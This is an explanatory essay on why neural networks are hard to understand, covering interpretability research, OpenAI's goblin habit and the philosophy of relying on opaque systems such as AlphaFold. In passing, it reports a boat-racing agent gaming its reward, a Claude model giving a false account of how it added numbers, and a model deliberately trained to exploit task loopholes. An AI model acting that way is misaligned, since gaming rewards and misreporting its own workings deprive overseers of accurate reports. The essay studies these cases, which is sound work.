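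Even a network with only two weights can be training-opaque if it was trained on thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded. Someone who drew weights at random could, with extraordinary luck, get exactly those of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, although one was never trained. Søgaard concludes that a network's history is irrelevant to whether it is inference-opaque.

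He offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. The exclusive-or network fits this, since it is easy to understand even though it has continuous values, a nonlinear step and unlabeled hidden units. But size alone doesn't seem to make a network opaque. A network with a billion weights all equal to 1 would add up its inputs, and an expert could explain it in one sentence. Size makes a network opaque when people can't find a much shorter description of what all the weights do together.

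Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a novel. A shorter summary is easier to take in but leaves out or distorts more of the original. Researchers can often delete 19 of every 20 weights with only a small drop in performance, but in a network with a million weights that still leaves 50,000. Other methods produce much shorter summaries, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification, but he cites research suggesting these are unreliable.

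### Looking inside

Some methods explain neural networks without examining their insides. Creel discusses one called LIME, introduced in 2016. It runs the network on inputs close to a particular case and fits a simple formula to the responses. A doctor might learn from this formula which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis.

LIME could explain the counting network's outputs correctly without revealing that the network was counting. When both inputs are slightly above 0, LIME would show that raising either one raises the output. When both are slightly below 1, it would show that raising either one lowers the output.

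Another method is to remove information and see whether the network can still perform its task. Boge describes a 2018 study in which physicists trained a network to distinguish collisions that produced a new particle from ones that produced only known particles. Physicists make this distinction partly by working out the masses of particles that existed briefly during the collision. When the researchers statistically removed information about those masses from the data, the network failed. Boge infers that it must have learned to infer the masses on its own. The result shows at least that the network depended on that information, but not how it used it.

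Interpretability researchers try to identify the calculation, and Gyges describes two of their best-known results. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, separated the internal activity of one of these models into many "features", which behave somewhat like switches. One came on when a text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it to stay on at a high level, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even when it was irrelevant.

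The researchers changed one element and the model's behaviour changed as they would expect, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. By the standard used here, they understood something about how the model works. But they had found only one dependence out of an enormous number, and knowing it doesn't explain how the model turns an active feature into a grammatical sentence about a bridge.

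Language models can add numbers that they are unlikely to have seen together in training, so they must do more than recall sums. Research published in 2025 suggests that some of them represent numbers as positions on a circle or a helix, and add by rotating. On a dial marked from 0 to 9, for example, a model could find the last digit of 73 + 37 by starting at 3 and turning seven places to reach 0. A helix also has height, which can represent the number's size.

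In a related study the same year, Anthropic's researchers compared a Claude model's internal calculation with the explanation it gave. After getting a sum right, the model said it had carried digits in the way children learn at school, but the researchers found that it had used a different method. A language model's explanation of how it works can be plausible but wrong, so asking for one is no substitute for examining the model's internal calculations.

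Gyges thinks researchers can explain a few things language models do about as precisely as they could explain a mousetrap, but that vastly more remains unexplained.

### Present or permanent?

A large network will probably always be opaque to any one person, in the sense that nobody could learn what every weight contributes. The same is true of the transistors in a laptop. It is harder to say whether groups of people, using computers and whatever concepts they can invent, could together understand all the important processes in a network.

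One of Schliesser's readers argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy made a decision, but that, as far as we know, no auditor could ever trace how a language model's training produced its outputs. Schliesser agreed with much of this but reasonably didn't want to rule out future developments that would make the internal steps easier to audit.

Gyges gives a reason why some neural networks might never have a complete explanation that a person could understand. If training produced a network with nothing wasted, any complete explanation would be as long as the network itself. For a large enough network, that would be too long for anyone to take in.

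Networks that still work after losing 19 out of 20 weights are not that compact. Even something with no shorter description can be easy to understand. A telephone directory can't be shortened without losing numbers, but each entry makes sense without the others. Gyges's argument would need a network that had no shorter description and whose parts also made no sense separately. Some network may be like this, but Gyges doesn't identify one.

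Boge and Grünke doubt that AI brings any new depth of opacity. Boge points out that even the makers of scientific instruments only partly understand how their devices work, and that combining devices from several manufacturers adds uncertainty. In his view, every sufficiently advanced measurement is somewhat opaque for similar reasons. This makes it less plausible that neural networks are uniquely beyond human understanding, but it doesn't make them less opaque. A physicist who doesn't know exactly how a detector behaves may still know far more about it than anyone knows about the inside of a language model.

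The results on the Golden Gate Bridge and addition show that people can understand at least some of what happens inside a language model. They don't show that people will eventually understand the rest, since researchers may have succeeded first with the easiest cases. That understanding is missing today, though the evidence doesn't show that it is unattainable. Its absence is a serious problem for the argument from ordinary technology, which depends on people having the understanding now.

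## Where neural networks differ from computers, cars and weather

According to the argument from ordinary technology, neural networks are in the same position as computers and cars. The table compares them one question at a time, which makes that claim easier to judge. It also includes the weather because, as with neural networks, nobody designed it.

| | Computers and cars | Weather | Large language models |
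|---|---|---|---|
| Did people plan how it works? | Yes, nearly all of it | No | They planned the training, which found the rest |
| Do the parts have assigned functions? | Yes | No | The layers have planned arithmetic, but no weight has an assigned job |
| Is there someone to ask about each part? | Usually | For most processes, such as how rain forms | For a few of the learned processes |
| Can people trace a fault to a part and repair it? | Usually | The weather has no faults, though forecasts do | Occasionally, but more often they change the training |
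| Do the known equations answer people's questions? | Engineers seldom need to start from them | Many of them | Very few |
| Would more specialists close the gap? | Mostly | They could explain more, but error growth limits prediction | Nobody knows |

### Grown systems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers don't understand their own creations. He thought their alarm was justified because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say exactly why it chooses one word over another. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. Engineers choose the architecture,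 the data and the training rule, much as a gardener chooses the species and provides water and a trellis, but neither decides the details of the result.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same contrast in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they accept that AI systems are code running on computers, but think these systems break many of the rules people expect human inventions to follow.

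The best example of a crafted system in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Like a neural network, Deep Blue was full of numbers, but according to the paper, its engineers could have explained what every number meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's behaviour. The engineers couldn't foresee all of Deep Blue's moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they still understood the program.

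Hochstein, who thought that people had long lived with partial knowledge of their technology, also thinks that large language models are different. In Surfing Complexity's *LLMs are weird, man* (2025), he admits that he would struggle to explain a zip, but he could learn how one works with some effort. He can explain how a computer stores the number two, which in eight bits is 00000010. He can't explain how Claude represents the concept of two, and neither can the engineers who built it. He calls this ignorance different "in kind" from the usual ignorance of complex systems. Research on how language models add has begun to explain how they represent numbers, finding them arranged on a helix, but researchers had to discover this arrangement, whereas engineers chose the binary code.

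The parts of a network are also hard to identify. Amodei reports that most neurons in a language model respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, so researchers first have to work out what to count as a part. Switching a part off to see what it does can be misleading. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes models in which several separate groups of components do the same job, and others in which the remaining components take over when researchers disable one. Most cars also have two brake circuits, so that a leak in one doesn't disable all the brakes, but mechanics know about both because engineers planned them and drew them in the manual.

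### A mysterious creature

Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, used more dramatic language in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an October 2025 speech. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look at AI systems, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

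Models increasingly behave as if they were aware of being AI systems. Clark takes this as a sign of something very complicated inside them that people can neither fully explain nor predict. He says his view doesn't depend on whether the models are conscious.

The weather is complicated and unpredictable, and the Camry's software was complicated too, but neither is a creature. Clark has a better reason for using the word, which is that AI systems can pursue goals in ways nobody intended. In 2016, he and Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. Instead of finishing the race, it kept driving in circles to hit the same high-scoring target, crashing into walls and catching fire. No one wrote this behaviour, but anyone who knows how the game awards points can understand it.

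Clark, quoted in Willison (2025), imagines Ford announcing that it can't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds, and calling this a long-term research challenge. The comparison works because carmakers can explain much of how a car might accelerate by itself. NASA's engineers couldn't rule out an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, but they could say which combination of faults would open the throttle. AI developers have no comparable account of what would have to go wrong inside a language model for it to do something harmful.

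### Critics who say the mathematics is known

Robin Hill, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Wyoming, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that deep learning is not mysterious. "We know exactly how deep learning works", she wrote, and called it a white box. In her view, it seems mysterious because people expect a network to use human categories. They are puzzled, for example, when a program that recognises dogs has no unit that stands for a wet nose. But the program may divide up the image in some other way, and people may not recognise dogs by their noses either. Physicians once explained personality by the balance of blood, bile and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those categories in a network.

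Hill is right that a network needn't contain human concepts, but it doesn't have to contain them for people to understand it. If a unit responded to a combination of curves that no language has a word for, a researcher could still understand it by finding out which images activate it and how removing it changes the output. Nobody knows both of these things about most units in a large network.

Others reply that "just mathematics" describes too many things to be informative. When the investor Marc Andreessen argued that restricting AI means restricting mathematics, Amodei answered, according to Fortune (2024), "Isn't your brain just math?" Gyges argues that you learn almost nothing about any given river from knowing that rivers are just water. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, which lets the left and right wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. Someone who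 asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an accurate lecture on quantum fields would not help them.

The equations of the atmosphere are more helpful than those of a neural network because they describe wind, heat and moisture, which people want to know about. A neural network's equations describe multiplication and addition. A network that writes poems and one that writes computer code can have the same equations and differ only in their weights.

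A more careful critic, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, argues in *The Black Box Myth* (2025) that people know how language models work, since the models link words by statistical patterns. He says companies exaggerate the mystery because awe helps to sell a product they can't control. But he describes a model as "an impenetrable cluster of numerical values" and grants that Amodei is accurate about what goes on between a network's neurons. So he and Amodei agree about what people don't understand, and disagree mainly about whether what people do understand counts as knowing how a model works.

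Salvaggio's complaint about secrecy is stronger. AI companies know which data they used, what hidden instructions they gave a model and how they judged its answers, and often won't tell anyone. "That's not a black box", he writes. "It's just a policy decision." *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes shallow opacity, which affects only users and the people a system makes decisions about, from the standard opacity of neural networks, which also affects experts. A company could end shallow opacity by publishing what it knows, but it has no explanation of the weights to publish.

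The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further than Hill or Salvaggio, telling the American and British governments that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opacity. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and that a partner at the firm later admitted it was. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai, Nanda and many other specialists whom people would ask about a network's insides set out the problems that their field has yet to solve.

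Another objection is that only part of an AI system is grown. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that a language model only predicts text, while the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans use traditional techniques that people can interpret. Engineers write the software that lets a model open files or run commands, and they can read it. But in a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex, the trained model usually decides which file to open and what to do next, so engineers can learn from the software how the agent carries out an action, but not why the model chose it.

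### Drugs, dogs and old software

Critics of Amodei's word "unprecedented" can point to things that people made and used long before they could explain them. Gyges mentions medicines, and aspirin is a good example. Amodei's best reply is that the chemists who made aspirin knew its structure but didn't understand the human body, which nobody had built, whereas engineers who train a network don't understand the thing they made.

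Selective breeding is a closer precedent. For thousands of years, breeders produced new kinds of dogs and wheat by keeping whichever offspring they liked best, without knowing how inheritance worked. Training a neural network similarly keeps whatever changes improve the result, without anyone having to know why they do. Breeding can also bring unplanned changes. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing parents only for tameness. Some of the later foxes also had floppy ears or white patches, although critics say some of these traits were already present in the farmed foxes he started with.

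Breeders start with a working animal, while a neural network starts as random numbers. That makes networks an unusual product, but this is a narrower claim than Amodei's. He concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain. Most of these are things nobody set out to make. "Unprecedented" is therefore roughly right about machines but too strong about technology in general.

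Old software whose authors have left is a weaker precedent, because somebody once knew what each line was for. Aspirin and dog breeding, like markets, can't support the argument from ordinary technology, because for most of their history nobody understood them either.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. While staff were checking the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless, but they were even more common in GPT-5.4 a few months later.

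OpenAI staff first looked at when ChatGPT mentioned goblins. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The hidden instructions for this personality asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI suspected that training had caused the habit.

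Part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, each answer gets an automatic score called a reward, and the model's weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for being Nerdy tended to be higher for answers with goblins or gremlins.

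This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI found that during training, mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It believes the habit spread because engineers reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training, and those examples mentioned goblins, which made the model more likely to mention them again. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

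Training a neural network resembles the weather partly because both involve feedback. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that feedback, sensitivity to starting conditions and sensitivity to context make both natural systems and neural network training hard to understand.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. Staff who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction, which The Decoder quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. The company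 evidently expected them to return once the instruction was gone, so the instruction had suppressed the habit without removing its cause.

The evidence that the reward favored goblins is convincing, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence about how the goblins spread is less conclusive, because two rates that rise together could have a common cause. A better test would be to retrain the model without the reward and see whether goblins disappeared elsewhere too. OpenAI doesn't report doing this, or explain why a reward for nerdiness favored goblins.

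### A squealing brake

Suppose a driver hears a squeal. A mechanic test-drives the car and finds that it squeals only when she brakes gently. She suspects the left front brake pads and swaps them with the right ones. The squeal moves to the right, so she fits a new set.

OpenAI's investigation began like the mechanic's, by asking when the fault occurred, and it also compared cases that differed in one respect. But the mechanic found a faulty pad, while OpenAI found a fault in how it had made the model. OpenAI was more like a manufacturer that traces all the squealing cars to one factory, then finds and corrects a badly adjusted machine there. That prevents the problem in new cars, and the manufacturer can send out new pads for cars already on the road. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI could only ask the model not to mention goblins. OpenAI's account doesn't identify which weights produced the habit, or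 how to change them to stop it.

Researchers can sometimes narrow down which part of a network is at fault. In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, a research laboratory, examined a small model while it gave this answer and found strong internal activity normally associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a Bible or a calendar, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

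Yudkowsky applauded, but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Replacing a car's brake pads doesn't make its steering worse, but this repair presumably makes the model worse at answering questions about dates, because it suppresses activity the model needs for them.

Amodei describes a test in which one team deliberately gave a model a bad tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in its tasks, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas OpenAI had no such warning about the goblins.

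### Would more specialists help?

When nobody at a telephone company understands some part of the network, the company can usually hire or train someone who does. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says that interpretability has also grown quickly, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that they still know little about why AI systems do what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 about a thousandth as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable. They would gladly see a billion dollars spent on it, but estimate that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Amodei is more hopeful and would "bet strongly" on a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside advanced models within five to ten years. These are guesses by people who follow the research closely, and their disagreement suggests that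 people know little about how large the task is.

Some of the work could be divided among people. Amodei says that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thinks that even a small one may contain a billion concepts. If each feature took a minute, a thousand people working 2,000 hours a year could read through the examples for 30 million features in three months, and for a billion in a little over eight years. Anthropic uses an AI system to label the features instead.

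People want to know how features affect one another as well as what each one represents. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. If most pairs hardly interact, as in Simon's building with thick walls between its rooms, specialists could each study one region and combine their results. But if a large share of pairs do interact, adding specialists would produce many more labels without explaining much of the model's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how far a large language model can be divided into regions that can be studied separately.

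### Differences of kind and degree

In several ways, neural networks differ from ordinary machines only in degree. Faults in ordinary machines can also take a long time to trace. Barr's team spent about 18 months on the Camry's software, while OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins less than six months after first measuring them. The owner of an abandoned program may also have nobody to ask, and be just as stuck until someone reads the code. Equations alone aren't enough to understand either a network or a car. A car also needs a description at a higher level than physics, but carmakers already have one because they used it to design the car.

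The lack of a plan makes neural networks different in kind, at least from other machines. Even in a badly written program, the programmer or someone they copied from meant each line to do something, whereas nobody meant a language model's individual weights to do anything.

How a network came about doesn't determine how well people can understand it. Nobody designed the heart or assigned a function to its valves, but William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that it pumps blood around the body, and a cardiologist today can say what will happen if a valve leaks.

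## Trust and reliance when no expert understands the instrument

A cardiologist who looks for a leaking valve with an ultrasound scanner may not know how the scanner turns echoes into a picture, but its engineers do. If a neural network then classifies the picture as showing a leak, nobody can say exactly how it produced that result. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the usual account of why scientists may use instruments they don't understand fails in cases like this. Her critics think that good tests can replace understanding.

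### Koskinen's argument

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, starts from Hardwig's observation that scientists can't check everything their colleagues do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust those colleagues, in the strong sense of counting on people who must answer for what they do.
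3. An instrument can't answer for anything, so scientists can only rely on it. They may rely on one they don't understand as long as somebody else understands it, answers for it and deserves their trust.
4. Many AI systems are essentially opaque, so nobody can fully understand them, including their developers.
5. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how these systems work.
6. So scientists who rely on them have no one suitable to trust, and the account in the first three steps doesn't cover what they are doing.

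The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. A climber relies on her rope and is disappointed if it snaps, but she trusts the shopkeeper who sold it, and he has betrayed her if he knew it was frayed. Scientists have grounds for trusting one another because they train one another, review one another's papers and keep records that others can check.

Koskinen wants a responsible person behind each instrument partly because instruments have choices built into them. A program that looks for tumours in scans can miss fewer of them if it raises more false alarms. When an engineer has written the rule that makes this trade-off, doctors can ask her to defend it. The developers of a neural network can still decide how readily it raises an alarm, but they may not know that it misses one kind of tumour more often than another.

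She gives the example of a small, colourful patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When it appears in a photograph, the classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is there. A scientist will probably notice if a program mistakes a seagull for a toaster, but may miss a subtler mistake. If nobody understands the program, nobody can tell the scientist what to look for.

Koskinen has no objection to scientists using opaque programs as a source of ideas that people then test by other means. But she argues that philosophers can't yet explain what justifies accepting a result because such a program produced it.

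The fourth premise is stronger than the evidence supports and stronger than she needs. Her argument works just as well if the necessary understanding is only missing for now, because a biologist who must decide this week whether to accept a result can't wait twenty years for somebody to understand the network.

The third premise is more doubtful. Chemists have used plant dyes such as litmus to test for acids since the seventeenth century, but nobody could properly explain why the dyes change colour until the late nineteenth. Relying on them was still reasonable, because chemists could compare the result with other signs of an acid, such as whether the liquid fizzed on chalk. So scientists don't always need someone who understands an instrument to rely on it reasonably. But litmus does only one simple thing and is much easier to check than a program that sorts millions of images.

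### Does responsibility require understanding?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first points out that much of the AI in science isn't opaque. Many researchers use simpler models, such as short decision trees, which they can follow completely and which often predict about as well. For the rest, he rejects the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. Taking responsibility for a system could mean either of two things:

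- fully understanding how it works inside
- being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Peters thinks only the second is necessary. Parents are usually liable for the damage their three-year-old does, though they can't explain everything that goes on in the child's head. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions.

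The example of the child shows less than Peters wants it to. Parents may have to pay for a window their child breaks, but that gives no one a reason to believe what the child says about the moon. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a 2024 response, which Peters quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She agreed that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their tools, but said they may still be unable to take informed *epistemic* responsibility, which means answering for whether a result deserves belief.

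Koskinen also answered the point about scientists' minds. In science, the justification for a claim doesn't have to describe the thinking that led to it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Nobody needed to understand the daydream, because chemists could judge his theory by how well it fitted what they knew of benzene's compounds. An opaque program may give a result without any such independent reasons to accept it.

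Peters replies that a neural network often can give reasons, with the help of other software. He imagines a specialist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to the plaques on a brain scan and citing her training on thousands of scans and her past accuracy. Developers can supply much the same for a neural network, since methods such as LIME highlight the parts of a scan that influenced its diagnosis. They can then cover up those parts and see whether the network does worse. If it depends on something irrelevant, they can remove that from the data and retrain it. Peters accepts that some uncertainty will remain, but human science is uncertain too, and he thinks trust and responsibility come in degrees.

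This works well when the highlighted area contains something doctors already recognise. Another specialist can look at the plaques and agree that they are a sign of Alzheimer's, so it no longer matters much how the network found them. If the area looks normal to every specialist, the map shows where the diagnosis came from but not why anyone should believe it, and doctors can rely only on the network's track record. Peters is right that developers can answer for that record, but answering for it is different from explaining the diagnosis.

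Another way to save the account would be to count the scientist and her program as a single thinker. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of someone's mind, and that people needn't monitor such tools any more than they monitor their own memory. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life about memory too. Historians, for example, look for documents to support a witness's recollections because people often misremember.

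### Evidence of reliability

In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an account called *computational reliabilism*, which makes a program's record central. It builds on Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Scientists can therefore be justified in believing a program's results without following its steps, provided they have good evidence that it is reliable. Koskinen lists the four kinds of evidence they accept:

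| Evidence | What it might involve for a program that forecasts floods |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program does its calculations correctly, and that its forecasts match measured river levels |
| Robustness analysis | Changing the assumptions or the starting data slightly and seeing whether the forecast stays much the same |
| A history of successes and failures | Looking up how similar programs have done on other rivers |
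| Expert knowledge | Asking people who study rivers whether the forecasts make sense |

Durán and Formanek add that the sources of this evidence must be reliable. A perfect score is worthless if whoever measured the river levels made them up.

Koskinen thinks this describes very well what scientists who use opaque programs do, but she objects that it doesn't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible for anything. Others can try to fill this gap. The evidence comes from people who check, compare and measure. Because those people can be careless or dishonest, scientists who rely on the program are trusting the people who tested it, even if nobody understands how it works.

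Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists can rely on an opaque system if experiments have convincingly established that it is reliable in the context where they want to use it, and if the researchers who ran those experiments deserve trust. His example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

### How accurate is AlphaFold?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures in the main public database by 2020, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a 2025 preprint. By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million.

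AlphaFold's developers at Google DeepMind know roughly where its information comes from. The network compares a protein's chain with related chains from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. But nobody can explain exactly how the network turns millions of these clues into a shape.

Structural biologists already had a good way of testing predictions. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023) describes CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994. Research groups receive the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, submit their predictions, and later learn how close they came to the experimental results.

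The main CASP score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and work out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If a chain has 100 amino acids and 75, 90, 97 and 100 of them are within these distances, the prediction's score is 90.5.

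Scientists generally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. AlphaFold2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and it scored about 87 on the hardest class of proteins. Its developers reported a typical error of just under 1 ångström in the position of a protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

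Later comparisons were a little less favorable. Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues found that a typical AlphaFold prediction differed from the experimental structure by 1 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein differed by about 0.6. They also found some serious errors in parts of the predictions with very high confidence scores, and recommended treating AlphaFold's predictions as valuable hypotheses.

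AlphaFold does much worse on some kinds of protein:

- Parts of many proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100, and in its first set of predictions for human proteins, only 36 percent of amino acids scored above 90.
- Some proteins switch between two shapes. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, explain that AlphaFold often predicts one shape accurately but has trouble with the alternatives. In a related study the same year, it succeeded with about 35 percent of the shape-switching proteins that had probably been in its training data, but with only one of seven that had not.
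- AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. A blog essay, *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, argues that people can't trust these predictions because the model tends to repeat structures it was trained on.

AlphaFold2 nevertheless supports Ortmann's argument. Independent assessors tested it on structures its developers hadn't seen, and they can answer for how they tested it. The choices that worried Koskinen remain, but some of them are now choices about the test. For example, the CASP score treats every part of a protein as equally important, although a drug designer may care only about the small pocket where the drug fits. Assessors can defend or change that choice without knowing anything about AlphaFold2's weights.

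The philosopher Eamon Duede agrees that scientists can be entitled to rely on neural networks, but thinks the basis for doing so is philosophically new. Litmus suggests it is older than he thinks. Either way, this defence differs from the argument from ordinary technology because it accepts that no one understands neural networks.

### A trilemma about AlphaFold

Even if scientists may rely on AlphaFold, it is a further question whether its predictions are scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* sets out three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

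1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human being knows it or has any way to find it out.

Most of AlphaFold's predictions have not been confirmed by experiment. If they are scientific knowledge, the second claim implies that they follow from some principle of protein folding that is also scientific knowledge. But no human knows such a principle. If AlphaFold contains one that nobody can access, the third claim is false.

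The preprint accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. To support the first, it says scientists use AlphaFold's structures from the database much as they use experimental ones. This may be less true of specialists. According to a blog by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, which is critical of AI, only 6 percent of structural biologists in one survey said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results.

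The preprint supports the second claim by comparing AlphaFold to a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that her own ticket will lose. Similarly, knowing that AlphaFold is usually right wouldn't be enough to know the shape of a particular protein. The preprint also imagines a guru who is good at predicting discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize, and says we wouldn't give the guru the prize.

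To reject the third claim, it uses Bird's view that science can know something that no individual knows. On this view, something counts as scientific knowledge if it meets three conditions:

- It is the sort of thing that could be stated as a claim.
- Science has ways of filtering out false claims of that sort.
- People or institutions use it to act or to make further discoveries.

AlphaFold's predictions meet all three fairly easily. The preprint argues that the hidden principle also meets them, since it determines the predictions and so influences which drugs researchers develop. But aspirin's mechanism also influenced what doctors prescribed in 1950, because it determined which patients got better, and it would be odd to say that science already knew the mechanism then. Tests and peer review don't filter the hidden principle either, since they check only the predictions. The preprint concedes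 that AlphaFold may use shortcuts unlike the way proteins really fold, in which case there might be no principle of folding inside it to know.

It is better to give up the second claim. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from an 18-year cycle in their records, and they seem to have known when some eclipses would come without knowing why the cycle existed. The comparison with the lottery fails because every ticket has the same odds, whatever its number, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein. A weaker version of the second claim, discussed in the preprint, would also accept predictions that come from enough data by a method that filters out errors. The preprint's objection is that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable. But reliability, properly tested, may be all these predictions need to count as knowledge, in which case nobody has to say that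 science knows a principle that no scientist knows.

### What a doctor knows

A doctor who uses an opaque system has less information to rely on than the assessors at CASP. In a 2025 paper, Eva Schmidt, Paul Martin Putora and Rianne Fijten discuss a doctor who uses such a system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that even if the system is reliable, the doctor has evidence of its reliability, and the prediction he accepts is correct, he still doesn't know whether the cancer will return.

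Their reason is that knowledge can't depend on luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time. Philosophers often express this as a *safety* condition, under which a person knows something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong. Schmidt and her colleagues apply a version of it to the doctor's own perspective. AI systems sometimes malfunction and he can't check the output, so for all he can tell, he could easily be wrong, and a mistake could cost the patient her life.

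This might rule out too much. A doctor who sends a blood sample to a laboratory can't check the result either, yet most people would say she knows her patient is anaemic when the report comes back. However, the laboratory's staff regularly test samples whose contents they already know, so they will probably notice if a machine goes wrong. Hospital staff could similarly test their AI system on the records of past patients, using cases where they already know whether the cancer returned.

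That would catch a system that had stopped working normally, but not one that had always been wrong about some kind of patient missing from the records. The doctor is unlikely to discover such a fault himself, since breast cancer can take years to return. So Schmidt and her colleagues' case is convincing for a doctor whose hospital doesn't monitor the system, or whose patient is unlike those in the tests, but less convincing for a doctor treating an ordinary patient in a hospital that checks carefully.

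### Familiar cases and new conditions

Tests can support strong conclusions about cases like the ones tested, even if no one understands the system. Suppose a system makes no serious mistakes on 100 cases chosen at random. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 3 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the true rate is probably below 3 percent.

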